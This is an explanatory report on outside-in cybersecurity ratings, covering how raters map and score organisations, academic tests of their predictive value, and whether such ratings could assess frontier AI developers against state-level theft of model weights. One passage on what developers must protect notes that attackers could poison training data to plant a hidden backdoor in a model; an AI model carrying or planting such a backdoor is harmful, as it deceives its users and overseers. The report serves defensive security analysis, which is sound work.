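# Outside-in cybersecurity ratings and whether they could judge the security of AI developers

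## What cybersecurity ratings are, and what AI developers have to protect

A cybersecurity rating grades how well an organisation protects its computers and data. The companies that issue the best-known ratings work without the organisation's help. They scan the public internet and gather data from other sources, looking for external signals, which are facts that an observer can establish without access to the organisation's own network. Examples include an expired certificate on a website, a database that answers requests from strangers, and an employee's password in a leaked file. The industry calls this approach "outside-in", and a company that issues outside-in ratings is a rater. The rater tries to estimate the organisation's security posture, meaning how well its defences as a whole prevent, detect and contain attacks.

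Bitsight, one of the two best-known raters, scores each organisation on a scale from 250 to 900, where higher is better, and updates the score daily from a year of data. It holds both ends of the scale in reserve, so actual scores run from 300 to 820, with an average of 720. Bitsight labels organisations at 740 or above "Advanced", those from 640 to 730 "Intermediate" and the rest "Basic". By its own count in February 2026, about 60 per cent of the organisations it rates are Advanced and only 5 per cent are Basic. Most of the scale therefore separates weak organisations from very weak ones. Bitsight explains that an organisation can fail in many ways but has to get several things right at once to do well. This scale suits a buyer who wants to avoid bad suppliers, but it leaves only 80 points, from 740 to 820, to distinguish between organisations as different as a competently run retailer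 and a defence contractor.

SecurityScorecard, a competitor, uses school grades. *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology*, by its vice-president for data science (Sohval, 2024), says that a score of 90 or more out of 100 earns an A, the 80s a B, the 70s a C, the 60s a D, and anything below 60 an F. The company also gives ten partial scores, for matters such as the speed of software updates. It grades more than a million organisations and refreshes the grades daily.

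The market is young. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* (2019) credits Bitsight with opening it in 2011. SecurityScorecard followed in 2013, according to its app-store entry, or in 2014, according to its slides in *The Evolution of CyberSecurity Risk Ratings*. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American consumer credit score, began to promote a Cyber Risk Score, which estimates an organisation's chance of a data breach within twelve months. Krebs on Security (2018), a news site on computer crime, reported that FICO and the US Chamber of Commerce had graded more than 2,500 American companies and then invited them to sign up to see how they compared. FICO also accidentally sent its subscribers a picture showing ExxonMobil's score as 587, against an average of 637 for large energy firms and utilities. A FICO vice-president replied under the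 article that the picture came from a test system and did not reflect current data, but FICO did not need ExxonMobil's consent to produce a score.

### Who buys ratings, and why

The best-established use of cybersecurity ratings is vetting suppliers. A company that gives a contractor access to its network or customer data exposes itself to the contractor's security weaknesses. Thieves used a supplier's stolen credentials to break into the American retailer Target and expose the card details of about 40 million customers. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) uses this case to introduce the problem, and cites a 2014 report in which 91 per cent of organisations worked with outside technology vendors and 76 per cent with outside providers of business services.

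Before ratings existed, a buyer could check a supplier's security by sending a questionnaire or an auditor. Edwards and colleagues object that both methods take time and money and give only a rough, qualitative picture that may already be out of date. More seriously, they argue, neither method links the weaknesses it finds to actual incidents, so the buyer cannot tell which weaknesses matter. They wanted a numerical measure that requires no access to the supplier and has a demonstrated relation to real harm. One of them, Jacobs, worked at Bitsight when he did this research, and the argument also helps make the case for Bitsight's product. It is still a fair criticism of questionnaires, because a supplier that wants the contract has a strong incentive to overstate its security.

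The case for judging a company's security from outside assumes, as Edwards and colleagues state, that visible lapses and later infections share a common cause, which they call security immaturity. They do not claim that the lapses cause the infections. Most external signals are not themselves ways in, and an expired certificate, for example, rarely gives an attacker access. But a company that forgets its certificates has probably forgotten other things too, and the same carelessness would explain a later infection.

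Like suppliers' customers, insurers and acquirers buy ratings. Insurers use them to decide whom to cover and at what premium, and acquirers use them to examine a company before buying it. Sohval also lists lending and trading decisions, reports to executives, and companies' checks on themselves. Investors began using ratings later. In February 2018 IHS Markit, a financial data company, partnered with Bitsight to launch a set of indicators for fund managers derived from Bitsight's scores. The following year, IHS Markit still described using ratings to pick stocks as novel.

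### The comparison with credit ratings

Raters compare their product to a credit rating. Bitsight does so in its marketing, and FICO gave its cyber score the same 300-to-850 range as its consumer credit score. Sohval explains that a poor security rating goes with a higher probability of a breach, just as a poor credit rating goes with a higher probability of default. In both cases, someone who cannot inspect the supplier's network or the borrower's finances gets a single number from a third party. Both numbers describe risk across a group, so borrowers with bad scores default more often, but many never default.

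The parallel is weaker when it comes to inputs. A credit score draws heavily on how the borrower repaid earlier debts, which is the behaviour the lender wants to predict, while a security rating draws largely on whatever housekeeping is visible from outside. Krebs on Security repeated a remark by Mike Lloyd, chief technology officer of the security company RedSeal, who likened this to judging a building's fire risk from "a photograph from across the street". The site itself was less critical. It acknowledged that internal tests give a fuller picture, but doubted that a company with prolonged public lapses was looking closely at its internal security.

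Breaches are also harder to track than loan defaults, which lenders learn about, because a breach can go undetected for years or the victim can keep it quiet. Anyone who checks scores against breaches therefore works from an incomplete list. IHS Markit found the most consistent relation between Bitsight's scores and breaches in North America, where it also had the most breaches to count. It suspected that companies elsewhere disclose less.

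A company with valuable secrets may well face an attacker who singles it out and works for two years to breach it, whereas nobody goes to such lengths to make a borrower default. Bitsight acknowledges in its own explanation of the rating that attackers determined enough to go after one particular organisation "will almost certainly be able to find a way to breach it". That hardly matters for a supplier of office furniture, but such attackers are the most important ones for a company that trains the most capable AI models.

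### What a frontier developer has to protect

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models are called frontier developers. Their most concentrated asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit American research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because they embody all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. RAND cited training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. Generating a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with finished weights cost an estimated half a cent or less. Someone who stole the weights would therefore avoid the cost of training and pay only to run the model. They would need computers and knowledge of the model's architecture,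 which they might infer from the weights, and the developer could neither monitor nor restrict what they did with it. The developer has one advantage, which is that the files run to terabytes and are therefore harder to steal unnoticed than a document.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. These exist in code, in documents and in researchers' heads. They are far less bulky than model weights, and some of the most valuable could be passed on in a conversation. Stolen weights give a state one working model at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the state trains afterwards, if it has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training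 a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had obtained this method before publication would have had a lasting advantage in making language models usable.

Better methods also make up for scarce hardware, which matters to a government that cannot buy all the chips it wants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after a training run that reportedly cost far less. They add that the published cost left out earlier research and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over 500 million dollars.

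Developers also have to protect the internal systems around the weights and methods. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force, lists the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could poison or use to plant a hidden backdoor, and the model's outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation. So developers have to prevent tampering and disruption as well as copying. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues are most concerned about a company close to automating AI research. They argue that a model's value at that stage lies increasingly in the research it does inside the company, and that a hostile state would have strong reasons either to acquire that capability or to keep a rival from having it.

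All of this concerns motive and does not establish that any state has stolen a frontier model. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. The press reports it cited were about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### RAND's five security levels

Since no defence stops everyone, RAND defined security by the strongest attacker a system should withstand. It sorted attacking operations into five classes by their resources and skill, and assigned each class a security level from SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative.

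| Level | Attack the system should withstand | Who carries out such attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attempts of moderate effort | Professional hackers, and capable groups that have no special interest in the target |
| SL3 | Operations by crime syndicates or insiders | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
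| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the best of which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, for the handful of targets they care about most |

State-level attackers first appear at SL4. These are intelligence services, military units or groups working for them, with large budgets, patience and tools unknown to the public. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues picture the equivalent of a thousand specialists who spend years and up to a billion dollars on the operation. RAND says a system at the lower four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, but is more cautious about SL5, where one could "plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most of them.

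These levels rest on expert judgement, which RAND drew from interviews with 32 specialists and from published sources. The specialists largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 and expected that developers would need help from the national security community. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and argues that private firms cannot provide SL5 at all, partly because each further layer of protection costs more while much of the benefit goes to society. The draft standard aims only to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

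In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and added a parallel series for training methods, ISL1 to ISL5. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at WSL4 and its methods at ISL2, a difference that a single grade for the whole company would hide.

Outsiders have little information about how secure a given developer is. In *Security*, an undated talk, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4, and she noted that nobody states this publicly. Governments and customers are therefore in much the same position as a firm that has to judge a supplier it cannot inspect, so an outside-in rating is an obvious option.

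Whether it would help them depends on two questions. The first is whether ratings predict ordinary breaches, which criminals cause in large numbers and companies eventually disclose. The second is whether anyone could judge from a similar rating if a frontier developer would withstand a state that had made attacking it a priority. Success at predicting ordinary breaches would not answer the second question. Many of the national security specialists RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and an attack that stays secret cannot lower a company's score.

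## How a rating is computed from public signals

To grade a company from outside, a rater identifies which parts of the internet belong to the company, collects external signals from them, and sorts the signals into classes called risk vectors, which it scores separately. The rater then adjusts for the company's size and combines the results into one number. Bitsight and SecurityScorecard both describe this procedure publicly, but neither publishes its exact formulas.

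### Finding out what belongs to a company

An IP address is a number that computers use to direct data to one another over the internet. Deciding which IP addresses, domains and services belong to which organisation is called asset attribution. All the later steps depend on it, because a rater that assigns someone else's server to a company will also count that server's faults against the company.

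According to Edwards and colleagues, Bitsight's researchers did much of the work of matching internet addresses to companies by hand in 2015. A researcher started from a company's main website, noted its industry and number of employees, and read its financial filings to find subsidiaries. The researcher then searched address registries and routing data for blocks of addresses allocated to the company or its subsidiaries, and a second researcher checked the result. By 2015 Bitsight had mapped 1.8 billion addresses, or 42 per cent of all those in IPv4, the older of the two address formats in use.

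Software now does most of the collecting, and Bitsight's staff check the result. Bitsight's *IP Address CIDR Block Mapping Process* lists four kinds of evidence:

- Regional registries record a contact for each block of addresses. Bitsight compares the contact's domain, street address and name with the company's.
- Routing data show which network operator announces a block to the rest of the internet.
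- Records from the domain name system, the directory that turns names into addresses, show where the company's domains lead.
- Certificates, the files with which servers prove their identity, tie an address to a company if the certificate there covers only that company's domains. The server could not complete a secure connection without the matching private key.

SecurityScorecard matches domains to addresses automatically. For each pairing, its software combines the confidence assigned to several sources and accepts the pairing if the total is high enough. Sohval concedes that attribution "can never be 100% accurate". He cites independent testers who found that the company wrongly attributes a domain typically less than 5 per cent of the time, and elsewhere in the same document he cites an assessment that put the rate below 1 per cent. Neither figure measures what the company missed, which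 may include servers that their owners have also forgotten.

Bitsight (2026) reports that small corrections to its maps usually leave the rating unchanged, and that the rest are as likely to raise it as to lower it. That should reassure a buyer with a thousand suppliers, because the errors will roughly cancel out. It is less helpful for judging one company, where the size of the error matters more than its average direction, and Bitsight gives no figure for the size.

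### Scanning and listening

After mapping the addresses, the rater checks what each one exposes to the public internet. SecurityScorecard scans more than 3.9 billion addresses every ten days on over 1,400 ports, the numbered channels on which a computer accepts different kinds of connection. In 2015, Bitsight's data came from roughly monthly scans of 250 ports. The scanner sends a request to each port and records any reply, which often includes the software's name and version. The rater looks up that version in public lists of known vulnerabilities, so it can infer a flaw without trying to exploit it.

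The inference can be wrong. SecurityScorecard's *How Does Scoring Work* (2025) claims only that the company's scans reveal the "possible presence" of more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. A company may run outdated software behind a filter that blocks the relevant attack, and Bitsight says it generally cannot see such compensating controls. Bitsight also rules out penetration testing, which means trying to break in, so it never finds out whether an attack would have worked.

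Some open ports are harmless. A web server has to accept connections from the public, but a database rarely does. Edwards and colleagues therefore sorted 21 common services by risk. They classed Telnet, an old way of controlling a computer remotely, as risky because it sends everything unencrypted, and its encrypted successor SSH as reasonable. Scanners also collect certificates and note which have expired or use weak keys. A company's public DNS records show whether it has set up three protections against forged email: SPF, which lists the servers allowed to send its mail; DKIM, which adds a digital signature; and DMARC, which specifies how other mail servers should handle messages that fail the checks.

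Raters also use data on infected machines, collected by intercepting the messages those machines send. A botnet is a group of infected machines under one operator's control, and each machine has to contact the operator for orders. Many botnets generate new domain names by a formula, so that defenders cannot cut them off by blocking one name. Anubis Networks, which supplied the botnet data for Edwards and colleagues, took the malicious software apart to recover the formula, registered some of the names itself and waited for infected machines to make contact, a technique called a sinkhole. Each contact reveals the address of an infected machine, which the rater's map links to an organisation. In 2015 Anubis monitored 120 botnets, using sinkholes and infiltrating the botnets that had no central server. It counted over 650 million infection days, each meaning one address infected on one day.

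An infection is stronger evidence than an expired certificate, because it shows that a defence has already failed. But a sinkhole detects only malware whose contact domains the researchers have taken over, so it misses a program written for a single target that reports to a server nobody else knows about. Raters also look for machines that send spam or scan other people's computers, and for employees who share files over BitTorrent.

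Bitsight displays leaked credentials, the usernames and passwords that circulate after a website is breached, but leaves them out of the rating. It explains that many websites never check whether an email address belongs to the person who typed it in, so a leaked record may have nothing to do with the employee it seems to name. Sohval's list of signals also marks exposed credentials as informational, meaning they do not affect the score. The caution is reasonable, but as a result neither score reflects the kind of weakness that thieves used to enter Target.

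Findings lose their effect on a rating over time. An infection or breach affects a Bitsight rating most on the day it occurs, and less as time passes. A badly configured server stops counting as soon as Bitsight can confirm the repair, or after 60 days if it cannot. SecurityScorecard keeps most scan findings for 45 days, but it keeps evidence of a ransomware infection for a year.

### From findings to a grade

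A large company will have more faults than a small one even if it takes equal care. Bitsight gives the example of a merger between two companies with similar security. The new company has the faults of both, so a raw count would make it look worse than either, although nobody's security has changed. Raters therefore compare each organisation with others of similar size.

SecurityScorecard plots the number of findings of each type against the number of addresses for more than 12 million organisations, and fits a curve through the averages. An organisation with no findings of a given type gets 0 for it, and one with the average number for its size gets 1. In the company's example, an organisation has three misconfigured domain-name servers that attackers can use to flood other sites with traffic. Only 12 per cent of organisations of its size have this fault, and those average two such servers,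 so three is a poor result.

How an organization's size is measured affects its rating. Edwards and colleagues divided infections by the number of employees, but they acknowledge that this works poorly for universities and telecommunications companies, where students' and customers' machines far outnumber the staff. Bitsight now measures size by the number of employees, the size of the footprint or the number of observations, depending on the risk vector.

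For each risk vector, Bitsight then ranks all the organisations it rates, giving an A to the top 10 per cent, a B to the next 20, a C to the next 30, a D to the next 20 and an F to the bottom 20. Bitsight says it uses ranks because security is hard to measure in absolute terms, and because ranks stay steady when a new kind of infection spreads everywhere at once. It also wants a rating of 500 to mean roughly the same from one year to the next, but ranking keeps that meaning stable only relative to other organisations. If attackers improved faster than all the defenders, every company would become easier to breach but the grades would not change.

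Bitsight weights its risk vectors in three groups: signs of infection ("compromised systems"), configuration and updates ("diligence"), and file sharing ("user behaviour"). IHS Markit's *Cybersecurity Factors*, an older factsheet based on Bitsight's data, gives very different weights from those Conry (2026) announced for July 2026 in *Ratings Algorithm Update (RAU26)*.

| Category | Older factsheet | Until July 2026 | Since 16 July 2026 |
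|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised systems | 55% | 27% | 26% |
| Diligence | 35% | 70.5% | 71.5% |
| User behaviour | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A company with clean machines but careless configuration would have scored well under the older weights but would score poorly under the current ones. How quickly a company repairs serious vulnerabilities, one risk vector within diligence, now makes up 20 per cent of the whole rating.

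SecurityScorecard derives its weights from past breaches. *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores* (Sohval, 2024) compares 16,583 cases of breached organisations with an equal number of unbreached ones that had footprints of similar size, and weights each measurement by its correlation with breaches. As a result, the company's list of signals assigns a high breach risk to a login cookie without a setting that stops malicious scripts from reading it, but a low one to a critical vulnerability in a server. The weights reflect which faults breached companies tend to have, whether or not those faults let the attackers in, so a company that used them to prioritise repairs might fix the cookie before the server.

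Finally, the rater multiplies each result by its weight, adds up the products and rescales the total. Bitsight rounds the rating down to the nearest ten to avoid suggesting false precision. Both companies lower the score of an organisation with a known breach.

### A worked score

Take an invented company with three risk vectors, each already adjusted for size and scored out of 100. It gets 90 for infected machines, 60 for software updates and 80 for encryption and email, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Its total is

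0.40 × 90 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 36 + 21 + 20 = 77.

The company then discovers that its poor result for updates comes from a group of unpatched servers that belong to a subsidiary it sold last year. It reports the error and the rater removes the servers. The score for updates rises from 60 to 90, and the total becomes

0.40 × 90 + 0.35 × 90 + 0.25 × 80 = 36 + 31.5 + 20 = 87.5.

The correction moves the company from a C to a B on SecurityScorecard's scale, though no defence has changed. The new score is more accurate, but the company could have gained the same 10.5 points by patching 30 points' worth of its own servers, or by persuading the rater to remove servers that it does run. A customer who sees only the two totals cannot tell which of the three changes happened.

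### Cloud hosting and shared addresses

Attribution was easier when companies owned the addresses they used. Servers rented from a cloud provider have addresses registered to the provider. Palo Alto Networks' *Network mapping*, the documentation for a product that maps companies' internet-facing systems, calls registration data "not useful for cloud-hosted assets." The product uses domains and certificates to find those assets instead. Cloud addresses also move between customers, sometimes within hours according to Sohval, so SecurityScorecard scans them several times a day.

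Raters deal with shared addresses mostly by leaving them out. Bitsight assigns an address to a company only if the company is its sole or main user. SecurityScorecard removes content delivery networks, which serve many websites from shared machines. These rules keep companies from being blamed for the faults of others who share their addresses, but they also reduce what the rater can see. A company could move its most valuable systems to shared infrastructure, and the rater would then see little except a website and some email records. This affects any assessment of AI developers that train and serve their models on rented computers.

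Even when the rater knows that a site exists, a scan can miss it if many sites share one address, because a visitor's browser has to specify which site to load. Tenable's *Do Not Take an IP-centric Approach to Attack Surface Mapping* explains that a scanner which contacts only the address gets no useful answer and misses the sites behind it. If the scanner does get an answer, it may describe the content delivery network's machine rather than the site's own server. Trend Micro (2025) warns users of its own mapping product that the ports and services it lists for such sites may be wrong.

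The provider has the opposite problem, because faults on its customers' machines can count against it. According to *Control and Responsibility for IP Addresses and Domains*, Bitsight credits internet providers and hosting platforms with the addresses they rent out. In late 2023 Bitsight introduced a new system for attributing assets at providers whose customers control their own security. Edwards and colleagues had written in 2019 that cloud services may shrink a customer's apparent network and inflate the provider's.

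Shared addresses also distort infection counts in ordinary offices. A router commonly puts hundreds of machines behind a single public address, so the traffic a sinkhole receives from that address does not show whether one laptop is infected or fifty. Edwards and colleagues therefore treat their infection figures as lower bounds.

### Unequal sets of checks

Two organisations with the same grade may have been assessed on different checks. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) studied records from one unnamed commercial rating platform. It covered only the platform's email score, which runs from 0 to 100 and draws on up to 40 checks. Removing duplicates from 375,408 records left 5,188 distinct configurations, each a particular set of applicable checks and their results. An organisation's configuration can change over time,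 and several organisations can share the same one, so 5,188 is not the number of organisations studied.

The platform runs only the checks that apply to an organisation. For example, it cannot check how well an email protection works if the organisation has not set it up. Hanad and colleagues found that low-scoring configurations tend to have fewer applicable checks. A likely reason is that the platform deducts points for a missing protection and also skips the more detailed checks of how well it works.

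To find out how much this matters, Hanad and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the platform's scores. Given only the results of the checks, the model was wrong by 1.46 points on average. Adding information about which checks applied and how many reduced the error to 0.78, so the set of applicable checks helps to predict the score even when the results are known. They then hid checks from the model. With only the 22 most widely applicable checks left, about 2 per cent of its predictions moved by more than two points, but with 18 left, 69 per cent did. They stress that this abrupt change is a property of their model and may not hold for the platform's own formula, which they could not inspect.

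The finding means that equal scores can rest on different amounts of evidence. Suppose a rater averaged its checks into a score out of 100. An organisation with 40 applicable checks would lose 2.5 points for one failure, while an organisation with ten would lose 10. The second organisation's score would also be less informative, because the rater would have examined less of its email system. A buyer who sees 80 for both cannot tell this unless the rater also publishes the number of checks behind each score. The study covers one platform and one kind of check, so it does not establish how large the effect is elsewhere.

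Bitsight has also had to decide how to grade missing evidence. Until July 2026 it gave an F for SPF and a C for DKIM to any organisation without detectable records, including those that had no domain and so could not send email. Al Rashid, Hadjinicolaou and Yang (2026) explain in *Bitsight's Ratings Algorithm Update for 2026 Makes Risk Vectors More Impactful* that organisations without domains now get "N/A", while those with domains but no records still lose marks. The change is sensible, but it means that some organisations' email security grades changed on 16 July because of a decision at Bitsight. Raters make many such choices, which help explain why they can grade the same company differently.

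### What outside signals leave out

Some defences produce no external signal, however complete the map is. Bitsight acknowledges that it generally cannot see how a company has configured its internal network. It therefore cannot tell whether the network is segmented, meaning divided so that an intruder on one machine cannot reach the rest. Two companies with identical websites, mail settings and update habits would get the same score even if only one had segmented its network. In the unsegmented company, a receptionist's laptop might be able to open the file store that holds the most valuable data. In the other, that store might sit on a separate network that only six people can reach, each from a dedicated machine.

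Staff vetting, locks, guards and rules about who may enter a server room leave no trace on the internet. A rater would therefore give a company the same grade whether it checks the background of everyone with access to its secrets or of nobody.

Public signals partly show how well a company detects intrusions. Bitsight records how long an infected machine keeps communicating, and an infection that lasts for months suggests that nobody inside the company is watching. But a company with no recorded infections may have excellent monitoring, or it may just have escaped the botnets that researchers can observe. Because raters do not attack the companies they grade, they never see how quickly a security team notices an intruder or how it responds.

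The rater cannot see any of these internal defences, so it assumes that an organisation with visible security lapses is likely to be careless about them too. This assumption can be tested only against records of actual infections and breaches.

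## Academic tests: forecasting incidents from outside measurements

The best-known academic test of this assumption is *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015), which tried to use only outside measurements to forecast which organisations would suffer a security incident. Its model correctly flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that had incidents and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others. Later researchers still compare their models with it. Two of the seven authors were also affiliated with a company, QuadMetrics, and the paper recommends the method to insurers and to buyers who vet suppliers.

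### How the 2015 forecast worked

Liu and colleagues collected 258 features, or measurements, of each organisation's network. Five describe misconfigurations, such as the share of certificates that browsers do not trust. Another 180 record how many of the organisation's addresses appeared each day, over 60 days, on public blacklists of spammers, phishing sites and machines that scan other networks. A further 72 summarise those daily counts, for example by how long periods of high counts last and how often they recur. The last feature is the number of addresses the organisation has.

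When the researchers tested each group of features alone, the summaries of bad spells predicted incidents best and the misconfigurations worst, but adding the misconfigurations to the other groups improved the predictions considerably. How fast an organisation cleaned up was therefore more informative than how many faults it had on a given day. Bitsight bases a fifth of its rating on the speed of repairs, which fits this finding.

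Liu and colleagues used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to turn the features into a forecast. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than a third of an organisation's certificates are untrusted, and then whether its addresses tend to stay on spam lists for more than a week. A single tree easily picks up chance patterns in the examples it learns from. A random forest builds each tree from a random part of the data and combines the trees' results into one probability, so that the effects of many of these chance patterns cancel out. The user then picks a threshold, and the model flags every organisation whose probability is above it.

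The victims came from three public collections of incident reports covering August 2013 to December 2014. About 700 were in Verizon's VERIS Community Database, 300 in a blog called Hackmageddon and 150 in a database of attacks on websites. For each incident, Liu and colleagues usually took the internet address of the victim's website, looked up the registered owner and measured all of that owner's addresses. This worked well if the victim owned its network. But when hackers defaced the website of the city of Mansfield, Ohio, the address led to Linode, a cloud hosting company, so the model learned from Linode's whole network instead of the city's. The researchers kept such cases because they would otherwise have had too few victims, but they counted each hosting company only once to limit the distortion.

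To select non-victims, they divided the internet's registered addresses into 2.9 million sets, each with a single owner, and drew at random from those without a reported incident. They trained the model on roughly equal numbers of victims and non-victims, because a model trained on all 2.9 million sets could have been right almost every time by never predicting an incident. They then tested it on a larger draw of new non-victims and on incidents that came after all those in the training data, and averaged the results over 20 draws. The results therefore show real forecasting, a strength that some later studies lack. Accuracy held up when the researchers extended the forecast from one month to a year.

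The random draw makes the task easier in one respect. An owner picked at random from 2.9 million is likely to be small and obscure, while an organisation whose incidents reach a public database is likely to be larger. The model's inputs include each network's size, so part of its success may come from distinguishing large organisations from small ones. Liu and colleagues deliberately included size, on the reasonable assumption that larger organisations attract more attacks, but a buyer can learn a supplier's size without a scan.

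### What a flag is worth

The two percentages in the main result apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 organisations suffer a breach. The model flags 90 of the 100 victims and 990 (10 per cent) of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 1,080 organisations it flags, or 8.3 per cent, suffer a breach.

The share depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the proportion of all organisations that suffer a breach in a given period. The same model gives these results for 10,000 organisations:

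| Base rate | Victims flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged organisations that suffer a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 950 | 32.1% |

A breach rate of one per cent a year is realistic. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (Hu, Levi and colleagues, 2022) found that between 1.00 and 1.55 per cent of 38,345 companies had a recorded breach each year.

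A flag is still useful at that base rate, because it raises the estimated risk of a breach from 1 per cent to 8.3 per cent. The absence of a flag lowers the estimate to about 0.1 per cent, since only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged organisations suffer a breach. An insurer with thousands of clients can use that difference to set premiums, but a customer who takes a flag to mean that a particular supplier will suffer a breach will be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

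Liu and colleagues also report a better result with a stricter threshold, which catches 88 per cent of victims in the three collections together and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the other organisations. Among 10,000 organisations with a base rate of 1 per cent, it would flag 484, of which 88, or 18 per cent, would suffer a breach. The paper's "overall accuracy" of 90 per cent is much less informative. Liu and colleagues point out that so few organisations are victims that a model that never flagged any would be more than 99 per cent accurate.

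### Which incidents the model learned from

Most of the incidents were attacks on websites and other public-facing systems. Of the roughly 700 cases from the VERIS database, 368 were attacks on web applications, 59 involved criminal malware and 16 were espionage. The Hackmageddon cases included 97 defaced websites and 59 floods of traffic meant to knock a site offline. Untrusted certificates were the most informative of the five misconfigurations, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because so many of the incidents were website break-ins.

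Sixteen cases are too few to show whether the model can forecast espionage. If it had missed all of them, its detection rate over the 700 cases would have fallen by little more than two percentage points. Attacks on web applications were the only type of incident with enough cases for a separate model, which identified 92 per cent of victims with a false positive rate of 11 per cent. The researchers also left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders. That was sensible for a study of network measurements, but a determined adversary can use either to obtain secrets.

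Liu and colleagues also looked up the scores of five companies behind the biggest breaches of 2014. With a threshold of 0.85, they count four as correctly flagged:

| Company | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan Chase | 0.92 | Flagged, but the score belongs to Online Tech, a hosting company it used |
| Sony Pictures | 0.90 | Flagged |
| eBay | 0.88 | Flagged |
| Home Depot | 0.85 | Flagged, exactly at the threshold |
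| Target | 0.84 | Narrowly missed |

These are weak successes. JP Morgan's score was for a supplier's network, not the bank's own, and Home Depot would have fallen below a slightly higher threshold. About a tenth of the organisations without a reported incident also scored above 0.85. Liu and colleagues regard the Sony attack as highly targeted and politically motivated, and say their method does not aim to predict such attacks. They interpret their score as the chance that an organisation falls victim if someone targets it. But the model had no data on which organisations were targeted, so it cannot separate an organisation's weakness from its attractiveness to attackers.

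### Infections as a substitute for breaches

Edwards and colleagues compared external signals from 36,982 organisations in 2015 with botnet infections. Anubis Networks could observe these infections without anyone reporting them, so the researchers used almost no incident reports. About two thirds of the organisations had no recorded infection.

The researchers measured association with Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high if organisations that rank high on one quantity also rank high on another. BitTorrent file sharing per employee had a correlation of 0.73 with infections per employee. Correlations were much weaker for errors in encryption configuration (0.18), faulty certificates (0.17), risky open services (0.14) and the share of services the researchers considered reasonable (−0.15). A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ranks.

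This pattern gives only weak support to the idea that visible carelessness reveals hidden carelessness. File sharing can infect a computer directly, because many of the shared files contain malware, and that is enough to explain its strong correlation. Expired certificates and open database ports rarely cause botnet infections, so they are a better test of a common cause. Their correlations are weak but unlikely to be due to chance, so the common cause probably exists, but these signals are weak indicators of it.

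Edwards and colleagues then fitted an equation that estimates the effect of each signal while holding the others constant. Together, the signals explained a little under half of the variation in infection rates. Organisations without certificate errors had 14 per cent fewer infections per employee than those with errors in a quarter of their certificates. For an organisation sharing 0.02 files per employee, the equation gives about 12 times as many infections per employee as for one with no file sharing. Nine in ten of the organisations with file sharing shared fewer files per employee than that. The paper reports a ratio of 318 for organisations with any file sharing, which is misleading because the equation gives that ratio for an organisation sharing one file per employee.

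Contrary to expectation, organisations without infections shared slightly more files per employee and had slightly more errors in their encryption settings than those with infections. Edwards and colleagues suspect the cause is the split between organisations with no recorded infection and all the rest, since hardly any organisation goes a year without an infection. When they fitted the equation to each industry separately, only file sharing had a consistent effect. The other signals mattered in some industries but not others, which is a reason to doubt that one set of weights suits every kind of company.

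The study's main limitation as a test of ratings is that the outcome it uses, botnet infections, is itself part of Bitsight's rating. The study therefore shows mostly that some components of the rating are correlated with another. The researchers also checked a small set of data breaches and found that organisations with breaches were more likely to have botnet activity or file sharing, but they call this result preliminary.

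### Ratings and reported breaches

Hospitals are a good place to test ratings because American law requires them to report any breach of health records that affects more than 500 people. Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, compared Bitsight's ratings with these reports for 2014 to 2019. Their sample had 257 hospitals that suffered a breach and 331 that did not, matched on ownership, teaching status, number of beds and finances. They used only ratings from before each breach, because Bitsight lowers a rating after a breach, which would have made the relation look stronger than it was.

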